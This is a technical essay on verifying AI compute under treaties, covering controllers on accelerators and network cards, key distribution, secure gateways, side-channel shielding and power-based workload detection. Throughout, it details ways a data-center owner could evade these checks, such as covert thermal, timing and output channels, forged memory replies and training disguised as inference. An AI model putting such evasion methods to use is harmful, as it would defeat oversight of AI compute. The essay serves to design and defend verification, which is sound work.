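The accelerator's own die is the most secure place for the controller. Signals that never leave the chip are much harder for attackers to change, and because the same manufacturing mask produces both the accelerator and the controller, nobody could divert accelerators before the controller was added. But only the accelerator's designer can put it there. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a controller to all leading designs might take one to four years. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, they add another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI work. Deep integration also makes a controller harder for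 outsiders to audit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which proposes spreading thousands of security blocks through the die, notes the smaller problem that its licensing process requires about 10 kilobytes of output. That is enough room to hide more than 300 256-bit keys.

A chiplet has most of the same drawbacks, and space beside the accelerator is scarce because the memory has to be close to it. A controller in the memory could read the model directly and take snapshots of it, but today's memory stacks have little or no programmable logic. Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some.

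A controller in the network interface can monitor much less but is much easier to install. Modern network cards already have programmable processors and cipher hardware, and a data center can replace one maker's card with another's, as Amazon has been doing in its NVL72 racks. The main obstacle is that large cloud companies have their own network management and encryption, which would be costly to replace. A server's management module would be even easier to swap, but the main data does not pass through it, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

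Cloud companies already use network cards to enforce rules. As *SADRA* (2026) explains, a programmable card can check every request to a remote machine, and software on the host cannot change or bypass the check. Nvidia has taken this further with BlueField Astra, announced in January 2026 for the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to its Blackwell rack. In Astra, a separate processor sets the network cards' rules over dedicated connections. A customer's programs can send data through the cards but cannot see or change their settings.

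This is close to the split that a chip control needs, but the wrong party may hold the trusted half. In Astra, the cloud provider holds it, and under a treaty the cloud provider could be the prover. Both designs are also meant to stop hostile software, not an owner who can open the card.

### Three regions on one card

A server might hold eight accelerators, ordinary processors, storage drives and network cards in one enclosure. Petrie and colleagues allow for several accelerators in an enclosure. The NVLink connections between the accelerators stay inside, so data can leave quickly only through the network cards. The frontend network card needs a controller as much as the backend cards do. The drives have to stay inside too, or the owner could carry data out on one.

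Each card has three regions. The red region exchanges readable data with the accelerators over the host bus. The black region handles ciphertext, outer headers and network protocols, and connects to the cluster network by optical fiber. An AES-GCM cipher engine sits between the two. The control region contains the guarantee processor and the stored keys. Gabrielson's encryptors have the same three-way split. Ideally, each region would be a separate chip with its own voltage regulator, since circuits on shared silicon leak to each other easily.

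The guarantee processor can read the red buffer and load keys into the cipher engine. The engine has no command for reading a key back, and programs on the accelerator cannot write to the guarantee processor's memory. Even so, the guarantee processor has to treat everything it reads as potentially hostile, because the owner's programs produced it.

When a program on one accelerator sends results to another server, it writes a block of data and a destination into the red buffer. The guarantee processor checks that the destination belongs to the approved cluster and copies a random sample of the block for later checks. The cipher engine encrypts the block and adds a MAC, and the black region adds a network address and sends it. At the receiving server, the cipher engine holds each packet until it has checked the MAC, so unverified data never reaches an accelerator. At 100 GB/s, holding a 4,096-byte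 packet adds only about 41 nanoseconds of delay.

*WADJET* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for accelerators on FPGAs, though it guards commands instead of network data. An outside authority encrypts a 96-byte job and gives it a sequence number. The gate verifies the whole job, marks the number as used, and only then writes the job's 12 settings to the accelerator, with the start command last. A power failure after the gate marks the number loses the job, but releasing the job first would let an attacker run it twice by cutting the power at the right moment. A network controller should likewise verify the data and mark its sequence number as used before releasing it.

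### The crossings

A red/black design can fail if its list of crossings between the red and black sides is incomplete. Besides the data path, the card has several connections that a designer might not think of as carrying data.

| Crossing | Who drives it | What may pass | How the design isolates it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data path | Accelerators (outward), network (inward) | Ciphertext with a MAC; checked headers | The cipher engine is the only link between red and black buffers | Packet lengths, timing and destinations carry information |
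| Direct memory reads | Guarantee processor | Read requests; samples of accelerator memory | Read-only access; accelerators cannot write to the control region | Forged replies |
| Management bus | Data center staff | Temperatures, fan speeds and fault codes | A censor enforces a fixed format and a rate limit | Slow covert channel |
| Debug port | Manufacturer, before sealing | Nothing after sealing | Fuses disable it; no pins outside the enclosure | A port that still responds |
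| Firmware update | Anyone can deliver a file | Newer versions with enough valid signatures | The guarantee processor checks each file first | Stolen signing keys; bugs in the check |
| Clock | A separate oscillator in each region | No clock signals | Buffers between regions; a battery-backed clock for dates | Heat or interference that changes its speed |
| Reset | Owner, by cutting power; guarantee processor | A request to restart | The card erases session keys first | Repeated resets that destroy records |
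| Power | Owner | Steady current | Separate converters, stored energy, voltage monitors | Slow changes in total power draw |
| Ground | Return currents from every region | Current from electrical faults | Separate return paths; fiber on the black side | A shared metal chassis |
| Heat | Accelerators; the owner's cooling system | Heat | Distance; temperature sensors in the control region | Deliberate overheating; readings that reveal the workload |

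The guarantee processor needs direct memory reads to check what an accelerator has calculated, because a result may never cross the network. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to forge the replies to these reads, since they pass through several components on the host bus. One defense is to require a hash of all the declared results before the guarantee processor chooses which to read. An attacker would then need correct results for the whole declared job, which takes about as much computing as doing the job.

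These reads must not give the host a way into the same memory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* addresses a similar danger by requiring the accelerator to block the host's access to the accelerator's memory before decrypting incoming data, and to finish encrypting outgoing data before restoring that access.

A program can leak data over the management bus, though slowly, by changing how hard the accelerator works to raise and lower its temperature. If the censor releases one reading a minute, rounded to one of 16 levels, the channel carries at most four bits a minute, and a 256-bit key would take at least 64 minutes to leak. Cooling failures need a faster response than one reading a minute allows, so the fans and emergency shutdown would have to work from sensors inside the enclosure, without waiting for staff.

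Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept a firmware update only if at least k of n listed parties have signed it. The processor computes a hash of the file, checks each signature against that hash and ignores a second signature from the same party. With k = 3 and n = 5, no state could change the rules alone or block a change that three others wanted. Small changes, such as adjusting a number within a set range, could need fewer signatures. An update can also change the list of signers, so a flaw in the update process could give an attacker lasting control.

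A counter is the simplest way to give each AES-GCM message a new starting value, but if a power failure returned the counter to zero while a battery preserved the key, the card would reuse its old keystream. The card therefore has to discard its session keys at every reset and agree on new ones. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, it would replace its keys about nine times a day.

### Power supplies that resist faults

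In an encryptor, the filters and separate converters mainly keep red signals from leaking through the power supply. In a chip control, they also block incoming disturbances, such as a voltage dip timed to make the processor accept false firmware.

Stored energy can carry a small processor through such a dip. A capacitor of capacitance C that supplies a current I keeps the voltage from falling by more than ΔV for a time

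t = C ΔV / I.

Suppose the guarantee processor draws one ampere at one volt and can tolerate a drop of 0.1 volts. A 100-microfarad capacitor then keeps it running correctly for 10 microseconds after the supply fails. A monitor that reacts within one microsecond can halt the processor well before it makes a mistake. An accelerator using 1,200 watts at about one volt draws around 1,200 amperes, so the same capacitor would last only 8 nanoseconds. The controller is therefore much easier to protect this way than the accelerator.

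If the controller halts at every dip, the owner can stop it at will. This is acceptable as long as the data path stops too, since the owner could do the same by unplugging the hardware. The design must therefore block traffic whenever the guarantee processor is down. The filters don't protect against a laser or an electromagnetic pulse aimed directly at the chip, so the enclosure has to keep these out.

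The monitors can also produce evidence. An owner cannot easily falsify an accelerator's power draw without physical changes. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 to study how well power draw reveals the type of work. It cites a set of five-second H200 recordings, 930 genuine and 680 adversarial, that covers 17 open AI models and 25 other kinds of program. Tests need to include disguised workloads, because an owner who knows the classifier can keep adjusting a forbidden program until it passes. Power measurements are probably best used as a check on other evidence.

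### How controllers form a cluster

In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the guarantee processors distribute the keys the cipher engines need. Before a job begins, the owner declares which controllers will send data to which others, for example that controller A will send to B and C.

1. A's guarantee processor looks up the public keys of B and C. Anyone can use a public key to encipher a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
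2. A generates a random session key, K_A, and loads it into its outgoing cipher engine.
3. A enciphers K_A once with B's public key and once with C's, and sends each of them the result.
4. B and C recover K_A with their private keys and load it into their incoming cipher engines.

B and C generate their own session keys for anything they send. A fourth controller, D, which is not listed in the declaration, can record all this traffic but cannot read it.

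Petrie and Aarne's listed procedure does not include a signature on the message carrying K_A, but it needs one. Anyone can encrypt with B's public key, so without a signature B could not be sure that the session key came from A.

The public keys in the first step can come from an outside authority or from a table stored on the card. An authority could approve each cluster, limit its bandwidth or duration, and keep a record of it. That would help a verifier, but the owner would have to reveal every cluster and wait for approval. A stored table requires no approval, but the parties have to trust whoever compiled it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that others can compare the tables.

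A uses one key, K_A, for all its receivers because AI programs often send the same data to many accelerators, and this way the card enciphers the data only once. If each receiver had a different key, the card would have to encipher the data 9,999 times to reach every other controller in a cluster of 10,000. The single key also makes it easy to avoid repeating a starting value, since only A is supposed to encipher with it.

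The weakness is that every receiver has K_A, which can be used to produce A's messages as well as decipher them. An attacker who extracts K_A from B can send C a false message in A's name that passes C's MAC check. The attacker can also read messages that A meant only for C. If every controller in the cluster communicates with every other, breaking one card exposes the session keys of all 10,000.

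To limit forgery, Petrie and Aarne suggest that A occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of its earlier traffic. B does not have that key, so C would discover a forgery at the next signature. If A signed once a second on a 100 GB/s link, up to 100 gigabytes of false data could arrive before C discovered it. Lost packets would also make it harder to compare the signed hash with the traffic C received. Signatures do not prevent eavesdropping. To stop that, the cluster has to exclude the compromised card and exchange new keys, which it can do only if someone notices the compromise.

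Forgery matters most for the running count of operations. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each controller attaches to its outgoing data a log of the operations that every accelerator has contributed. A receiver keeps the highest figure it has seen for each accelerator, because adding up totals would count some work twice. If A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, A would get 5,000 instead of 3,000. An attacker with K_A could send in data and omit the operations that produced it from the log. The log is small enough for a designer to authenticate it with a separate key for each pair of controllers and keep the shared key for bulk data.

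Some network switches speed up training by adding results from many accelerators as the results pass through the switch. A switch cannot do this with AES-GCM ciphertext. It would need the session keys, and therefore its own guarantee processor and enclosure. Otherwise, the cluster would have to do without the feature.

### Bandwidth and the cost of enciphering

The closer a controller is to the accelerator, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate the load by comparing the cipher's operations with the accelerator's own speed. AES with a 256-bit key takes roughly 50 operations per byte, and authentication brings this to about 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations a second. For a connection carrying B bytes a second, the cipher's share of this capacity is

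75B / (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

This is about 3% for the 900 GB/s that an H100 can exchange with other accelerators. Petrie and Aarne's calculation for the host bus uses 3,000 GB/s in print, but their answer of 0.5% fits the correct figure of 128 GB/s. The table applies the same method to a modern 800 Gb/s network card and to Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 accelerator, which Nvidia rates at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second.

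| Connection | H100 generation | Cipher's share | Rubin | Cipher's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3 TB/s | 11% | 19.2 TB/s | 8% |
| Other accelerators (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3% | 3 TB/s | 1.3% |
| Host processor | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 900 GB/s | 0.4% |
| Network | 100 GB/s | 0.4% | 450 GB/s | 0.2% |

Rubin's host figure is based on the assumption that two accelerators share their processor's 1.8 TB/s link equally. Rubin's network figure includes both directions, while the older card's 100 GB/s includes only one. The older card would need about 0.8% to encrypt and decrypt at full speed in both directions.

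The shares fell between the two generations because computing speed grew faster than bandwidth. They are only a rough guide to the size of the task, because the H100's headline speed comes from matrix-multiplication circuits, which are poorly suited to running a cipher. A designer would use dedicated hardware instead. A cipher circuit that processes one 16-byte block per tick of a 1 GHz clock handles 16 GB/s, so an 800 Gb/s card would need seven such circuits for each direction. Nvidia now offers up to 1.6 Tb/s on a storage processor that uses its ConnectX-9 network card, which would need 13 for each direction. AES-GCM can process many blocks at once, so adding circuits increases throughput.

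A card without enough cipher hardware could authenticate only a random sample of blocks, as in the low-overhead scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe. That scheme does not encrypt the traffic, so readable data would go out on the black side. The scheme might still be useful for checking a cluster, but the card would no longer have a red/black design.

### Link encryption on 2026 hardware

Public details of encryption between accelerators were not yet available in April 2025, but the feature has since arrived. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) describes NVLink encryption for up to eight Blackwell accelerators in one server. For the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia advertises a single security domain that spans 72 accelerators, 36 ordinary processors and their connections. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus.

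The best measurements of the slowdown from encryption come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same workloads on a server with eight B200 accelerators, with and without Nvidia's protected mode. Encryption slowed NVLink copies by 11% to 18% and increased the delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Training steps took 11% to 13% longer in two tests and 24% longer in a third that used 8-bit numbers. Answering users' requests was about 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software and more than 30% slower with poor configurations.

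These slowdowns are much larger than you would expect from the 3% estimate for NVLink. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption added almost nothing to the time spent on calculation, but the accelerators lost time waiting for data. A designer who counts only the cipher's operations will therefore underestimate how much a controller slows a busy link.

Encryption speed depends heavily on the implementation. In protected mode, the host bus carried about 10 GB/s at best, compared with more than 50 GB/s without encryption, because one CPU core encrypted the traffic for each accelerator. A network card with its own cipher engine would avoid that bottleneck.

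Nvidia's encryption does not make its accelerators flexHEG devices, because no guarantee processor applies the verifier's rules to decide who gets the session keys. The factory does fuse a private signing key into each chip, and according to Nvidia, software, firmware and the host never have access to it. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Blackwell also depends on the host processor to isolate its memory and verify code.

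The protected mode also interferes with the controller because it blocks direct transfers between a network card and the accelerator's memory. Data has to go through the host's memory and the slow encrypted bus instead. The guarantee processor's memory reads would fail for the same reason. Asad and Grunseid expect a new standard called TDISP to solve the transfer problem by letting a device such as a network card join the protected area. The system they tested in 2026 did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

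Even with TDISP, the operator may not want the network card to see readable data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator, and for the accelerator to encrypt results before the host can reach them. This protects well against a compromised host, but a controller in the network interface would then receive only ciphertext on its red side unless the accelerator gave it the keys.

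### What the controller cannot see

An owner can create the same problem on purpose. A program on the accelerator can encrypt its results before writing them to the red buffer. The controller can still measure how much data left and identify which controllers received it, but it can't read the data. Requiring all outgoing data to match a declared calculation would help, but the guarantee processor would then have to check those calculations. Petrie and Aarne would ideally make that processor as fast as one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. It would be hard to make it that fast while keeping it simple enough for rival states to audit, as intended.

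Most of the traffic never reaches the network card. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVLink can carry 216 TB/s, according to Nvidia, while the network connections total 32.4 TB/s. If the whole rack were in one enclosure, controllers on its network cards would miss up to 87% of this combined capacity, as well as all the traffic between the accelerators and their memory. The rack could also do a lot of work without using the network. At 40% of its top 8-bit speed, it would take about 230 days to complete 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit Petrie and Aarne use as an example. Eight of the same accelerators would need more than five years, so a smaller enclosure would allow much less hidden work. But it would also put more NVLink cables outside, each of which would need its own controller.

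The commands that tell an accelerator what to calculate come from the host processor and also bypass the network card. Petrie and Aarne suggest logging each small program that an accelerator runs. They assume about ten programs a second at one kilobyte each, or 10 kilobytes of log per second. Asad and Grunseid's simulation of a model generating text launched about 181 of these programs in 2.6 milliseconds, which is almost 70,000 a second. At one kilobyte each, the log for one accelerator would grow by nearly 70 megabytes a second. Much of the log would be repetitive and could be recorded compactly, but Petrie and Aarne's estimate looks far too low for this kind of work. A gate like the one in *WADJET* could check commands before they reached the accelerator, but the jobs in *WADJET* are only 96 bytes long.

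The cipher engine also makes the cluster's traffic unreadable to any other monitoring equipment. Cankaya and colleagues, who would put their devices outside the servers, handle encrypted links by recording hashes of the ciphertext and having the prover store the session keys for later checks. In this layout, the prover never has those keys, so these checks would require the guarantee processor to release them after each session.

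## Separation when neither party trusts the other's chips

A flexHEG device is useful only if both the owner and the verifier trust its guarantee processor. Two rival states have no common certifier, and each may suspect that the other has tampered with any chip it designed or made.

Inspecting the chips would probably not be enough to establish trust in them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) evaluates ways of checking a chip from design through manufacture and finds that no single technique provides sufficient protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips. One difficulty is that an attacker in the factory can change how a transistor behaves by altering the trace impurities in the silicon. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is very hard to see even with an electron microscope.

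Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* reports that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and failed with anything more complex than a very minimal chip. The paper is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya advises states to stop looking for a processor they can both trust. Under this proposal, the accelerators stay untrusted, each party uses its own chips to check the other's, and the two jointly inspect only simple parts, such as optical fiber and metal enclosures, that control what crosses the boundary.

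### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues call their version of this boundary the Secure Gateway Device. It sits between a data center's internal network and the outside world, usually just inside the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic, so it handles readable packets, such as one carrying part of a model's answer to a customer.

A sender can freely choose some numbers in the packet's header, such as the port number and the starting sequence number of a connection. Choosing one of 28,000 ports can convey almost 15 bits. The gateway therefore contains an "active warden", which overwrites all such fields and sets unused padding to zero. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right program.

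The new values have to be unpredictable, because a stranger who could guess the sequence numbers might hijack the connection. But if either party chose them, that party could use them to send messages. So the parties generate them together. Each party's device picks a random number and commits to it, for example by sending a hash. Once both have committed, they reveal the numbers, and the gateway combines them by exclusive or. As long as one party picks at random, the other cannot steer the result. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that generating them doesn't delay packets, and both parties can check from the warden's output that it used the right ones.

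The gateway then holds the packet and releases it on a fixed schedule. This removes most, but not all, of the information in its timing. In a 10-millisecond window, a 100 Gb/s link can carry up to 625,000 small packets, so the number sent can convey about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections could convey much more, because the prover controls all the connections. Cankaya and colleagues would fix both the order and the number of packets per connection in each window. After that, only the opening and closing of connections would carry information.

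The gateway also hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier over a separate fiber. A splitter on this fiber gives the prover a copy of the light, and the prover computes the same hashes from its own records to confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else. A malicious hash processor could still signal through the timing of the hashes, so the hashes first pass through a re-timer that the prover controls. The prover might use the re-timer to alter the hashes, so another splitter returns the re-timer's output to the hash processor for comparison.

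The hardware requirements are modest. On pessimistic assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators sends out about 320 Gb/s when answering users. Twelve hash circuits could process 410 Gb/s and would use about 13% of an FPGA costing around $4,000. An FPGA is also harder to sabotage in advance, because the manufacturer does not know what circuit the buyer will load. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but the complete design still needs testing in hardware.

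### Orange and blue

In their diagrams, Cankaya and colleagues draw a part in orange if the verifier relies on it to behave correctly and in blue if the prover does. The verifier's hash processor is orange, for example, and the prover's re-timer is blue. Unlike red and black, which describe the information on a wire, these colors show who loses if a part misbehaves. An encryptor's designer doesn't need orange and blue because one owner relies on every part.

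The gateway needs both pairs. The fiber into the hash processor carries readable customer data, so it is red to the prover, but it ends in a device the prover regards as hostile. An ordinary red/black installation would never allow this. The prover can accept this connection only because it controls and monitors the hash processor's exits. Rushby's encryptor design similarly let the red processor run malicious software as long as its only wires led to the cipher and the censor.

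The hashes are supposed to be black, but no key protects them, so a hash hides its input only if the input is hard to guess. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could compute all 200,000 hashes beforehand and read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialized chip computing 200 trillion hashes a second could, within a month, guess any sensible sequence of fewer than seven tokens. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each hash. With 1,000 plausible choices for each token, ten tokens allow 10³⁰ combinations, which the same chip would need about 160 million years to try. Hashing a hundred packets together would also solve the problem.

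### Splitters, one-way links and fresh light

The simplest splitter is two optical fibers with their glass cores fused together, so that the light divides between them. It contains no logic that could be malicious, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If the inspector wants to take it to a laboratory, the operator can swap in another. The receivers that turn the light back into bits are much more complicated because they contain digital processors, so each party has to supply its own.

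One-way links are necessary where the verifier sends requests into a room that contains the prover's secrets. Cankaya would add an optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, to the usual parts of a data diode. Splitters on both sides of the isolator would let the prover check for light traveling the wrong way. This improves on an ordinary data diode, where the prover has to trust that such light is blocked.

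Light can also carry information that an ordinary receiver ignores, such as small changes in wavelength or polarization. Optical-electrical-optical conversion removes this information by turning the incoming light into electrical bits and using a new laser to send the same bits onward, so none of the original light gets through. The converter can also release the bits in batches to hide their original timing. The prover would operate this converter on the verifier's outgoing messages, and a splitter would let the verifier confirm that the bits had not changed.

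### Checking the records

The hashes commit the prover to a record of the traffic without revealing it. To check the record, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one. The prover has to keep all the data in the meantime. For 100,000 accelerators, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would take up to 1,260 petabytes of storage a year, or about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the data center's cost.

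Someone then has to examine the data without giving it to the verifier. Cankaya proposes at least three small computer clusters inside the prover's data center, each isolated from the others. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. They all receive the same data, repeat the calculation and check it against the agreed rules, and nothing leaves until their outputs match.

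Comparing outputs in this way resembles the check in Federal Standard 1027, where two cipher units had to agree before the equipment could transmit. The clusters would come from different suppliers, which makes a shared fault like the KW-37's less likely. But the verifier's cluster could deliberately give a wrong answer and block the output, which would give the verifier one bit of information. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

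Repeating the calculations quickly requires AI accelerators, which are too complicated to trust. In Cankaya's solution, a small, simple processor gives the accelerator the declared inputs but withholds the prover's claimed result. The simple processor then compares the two results itself, so a sabotaged accelerator cannot forge a match because it never receives the claimed result.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar system, with an interlock that records commitments to encrypted traffic. It gives three ways to check the calculation: the prover repeats it inside the verifier's enclosure, the verifier repeats it inside the prover's, or the prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. Such proofs would remove the need for a shared room, but they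 are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

### The leak through model outputs

The gateway's largest remaining leak is the one through the model's own answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the tolerance for rounding differences, which arise when chips add numbers in a different order, leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. For 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens a second each, this gives the worst-case figure of 40 Mbit/s:

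200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

The estimate assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the prover controls every answer, so a real leak would probably be smaller. The estimated leak is still several orders of magnitude larger than anything else that gets through the gateway.

If a checker could replay a computation exactly, it would not need to tolerate small numerical differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that common software for running language models already gives identical results under identical conditions, if it avoids operations whose order can change from run to run. The checker needs to know the chip model, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the chip processed together. With these details, Cankaya's software emulator reproduced results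 from several kinds of Nvidia chip without using the same hardware. The rounding errors in an answer are then evidence of which chip and software produced it. The emulator is a proof of concept and has not been optimized for speed, but a checker only has to replay a small sample.

The other remedy is to let the warden add just enough noise to the model's token probabilities to mask the rounding differences. The warden would then have to exchange data with the cluster for every token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this adds microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. Exact replay seems preferable because it doesn't change the model's answers.

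### Shielding racks from their owner

A gateway is useful only if data cannot leave by another route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (May 2026) applies shielding, filters and noise to racks of AI chips whose owner may have hidden a transmitter in them, to limit leakage to a few kilobits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, extracting a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take more than three years.

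This aim is much looser than the military one, and MIRI argues that it makes the defenses far cheaper. MIRI assumes that a cheater must avoid being caught even once, so the verifier can combine imperfect barriers with sensors, guards and surprise inspections.

The Shannon–Hartley formula shows how weak a hidden signal has to be. To hold a channel with a bandwidth of 1 GHz to 1,000 bits a second, the verifier needs

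log₂(1 + S/N) = 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10⁻⁶,

which gives a signal-to-noise ratio S/N of about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷. The signal must have about 1.4 million times less power than the noise, or roughly 62 dB less (for power, the number of decibels is 10 log₁₀ of the ratio). The figure describes the signal at the eavesdropper's receiver, so it is not the same as 62 dB of shielding. If the signal would otherwise arrive 20 dB above the noise, the verifier has to find 82 dB, partly by weakening the signal and partly by adding noise.

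MIRI's example is a sheet-metal enclosure around eight NVL72 racks, with more metal between the racks. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz, but this one needs large openings for air, power, water and fiber, so MIRI adds jammers inside it. American cipher stations in the 1950s masked their signals more crudely, by running ten teletypewriters at once. The jammers' noise is better because only the verifier can predict and subtract it. The verifier's own sensors could therefore still detect a hidden transmitter. Researchers using ordinary radios have canceled 39 dB of known jamming by subtracting it. The verifier could also switch the jammers off without warning and listen during the gap.

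Other routes need different barriers. An air gap between racks stops vibration from passing through the metal. Cooling water can fall through the air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts both vibration and electrical signals in the water. Converting the optical signal on the fibers to an electrical one and back again blocks any extra signals in the light.

The power cables are more difficult. Filters sold for TEMPEST use typically pass signals of up to several kilohertz along with the supply frequency. If a cable has a usable bandwidth of 10,000 hertz and the signal has 100 times the noise power, its capacity is about 66,600 bits a second. The 64 cables in MIRI's example could then carry 4.3 million bits a second, about a thousand times the target. MIRI would also add noise to the cables and expects this to cut capacity to tens of bits a second per cable. At 50 bits a second each,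 the cables would still carry 3,200 bits a second in total, a large part of the allowance.

MIRI puts the materials for eight racks at $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price, assuming $4 million per rack. Power filters are probably the largest item, and they are the hardest to price because manufacturers now make them mostly by hand in small numbers. The estimate leaves out guards and inspectors, who could cost much more. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden parts could destroy $40 million worth of equipment. Monitoring training would also require hundreds of fast optical converters for each group of racks, costing up to several percent of the servers' price.

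This comes from a three-week desk study, and nobody has built a prototype. The 62 dB figure is sound because it follows directly from the formula, but a ventilated metal box with doors, combined with jammers, is much less certain to achieve it at every frequency. MIRI claims its list of physical channels is complete and invites others to find gaps.

At 5,000 bits a second, a page of 2,000 characters takes about three seconds to send, so the limit would not stop someone from running a secret calculation and sending out a short result. To detect that, the verifier needs evidence of what the chips are doing.

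### Measuring the power that filters hide

Power draw could provide this evidence, but MIRI's filters and noise are meant to keep information off the power cables. Two studies from fall 2026 tested how much a verifier could learn from power measurements.

The September study, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in an H200's power cables 10 million times a second, using a clamp-on probe. It recorded each of the 17 models during three kinds of training and while processing text, with ten runs of each. A classifier first determined whether a recording showed AI work, then whether that work was training or inference (running a finished model). It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 55% of the time.

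Training is recognizable mainly by brief drops in the chip's power use. These occur when the chip periodically pauses its calculations to update the model's parameters, because this step depends more on memory than on arithmetic. A verifier wouldn't need an especially fast meter to detect the drops, since accuracy was still about 95% with 38,000 readings a second.

The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69% in the examples they reported. They then tested each disguise on a detector that had learned from the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training in three cases and 48% to 88% in the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the characteristic drop in power raised the last figure to at least 98%. This is encouraging, but all the recordings came from a single H200 running fairly small models. The inference runs also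 only processed existing text and did not generate answers token by token, which is a large part of what a commercial chatbot does.

Almost all of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and the differences between types of work were clearest below 200 Hz. A power filter would let the lowest frequencies through, but MIRI's added noise would mask them. A meter outside the enclosure would therefore be of little use for telling types of work apart unless the verifier could subtract the noise accurately.

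The verifier could put the meter inside, between the chip and the filter, but the meter's readings would then be red. Researchers have used physical measurements of this kind to recover the structure of AI models, so the prover would object to sending the readings to the verifier. The parties could treat the meter like the hash processor, sending out only hashes of its readings and analyzing a sample of the readings in the shared room.

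Filters are less of a problem for measuring the total energy a chip uses, because they hardly change it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a measurement would leave room for. Their study appeared in October and they revised it in November. They divide the measured energy E into three parts:

E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E₀.

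C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy each operation takes, and E₀ is the overhead, such as the energy an idle chip uses. The verifier knows E and C_d but only a range for each of the others. An operation's energy depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage. If the declared work used less energy than it could have in an honest run, the difference could have powered hidden work.

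Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100. With the declared number format known, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the overhead was uncertain by 41 watts. A hidden operation took at least 0.51 picojoules. If the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity of 312 trillion operations a second, its power draw is uncertain by about 143 watts, and the uncertainty in the overhead raises the total to 184 watts. That is enough power for about 361 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared format. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format.

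This worst case assumes that everything favors the cheat at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising the total energy above what an honest run could have used. With only a meter, the true limit on hidden work is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, which is poor even at the low end. The following table shows how more information helps. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

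| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter cannot rule out (worst case) |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 times the chip's capacity |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model calculations tested | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, never cold and idle | 0.059 |

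If the last figure applied to a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, work equivalent to that of 5,900 accelerators could still go undetected. Kimpson and colleagues give no figure for a whole cluster, where the owner can also choose how to divide the work. They measured energy with the chip's own counter, but a verifier would need an external meter. The probe in the September study could not be that meter because it does not register steady current. A verifier checking both the type and the amount of work would therefore need two instruments.

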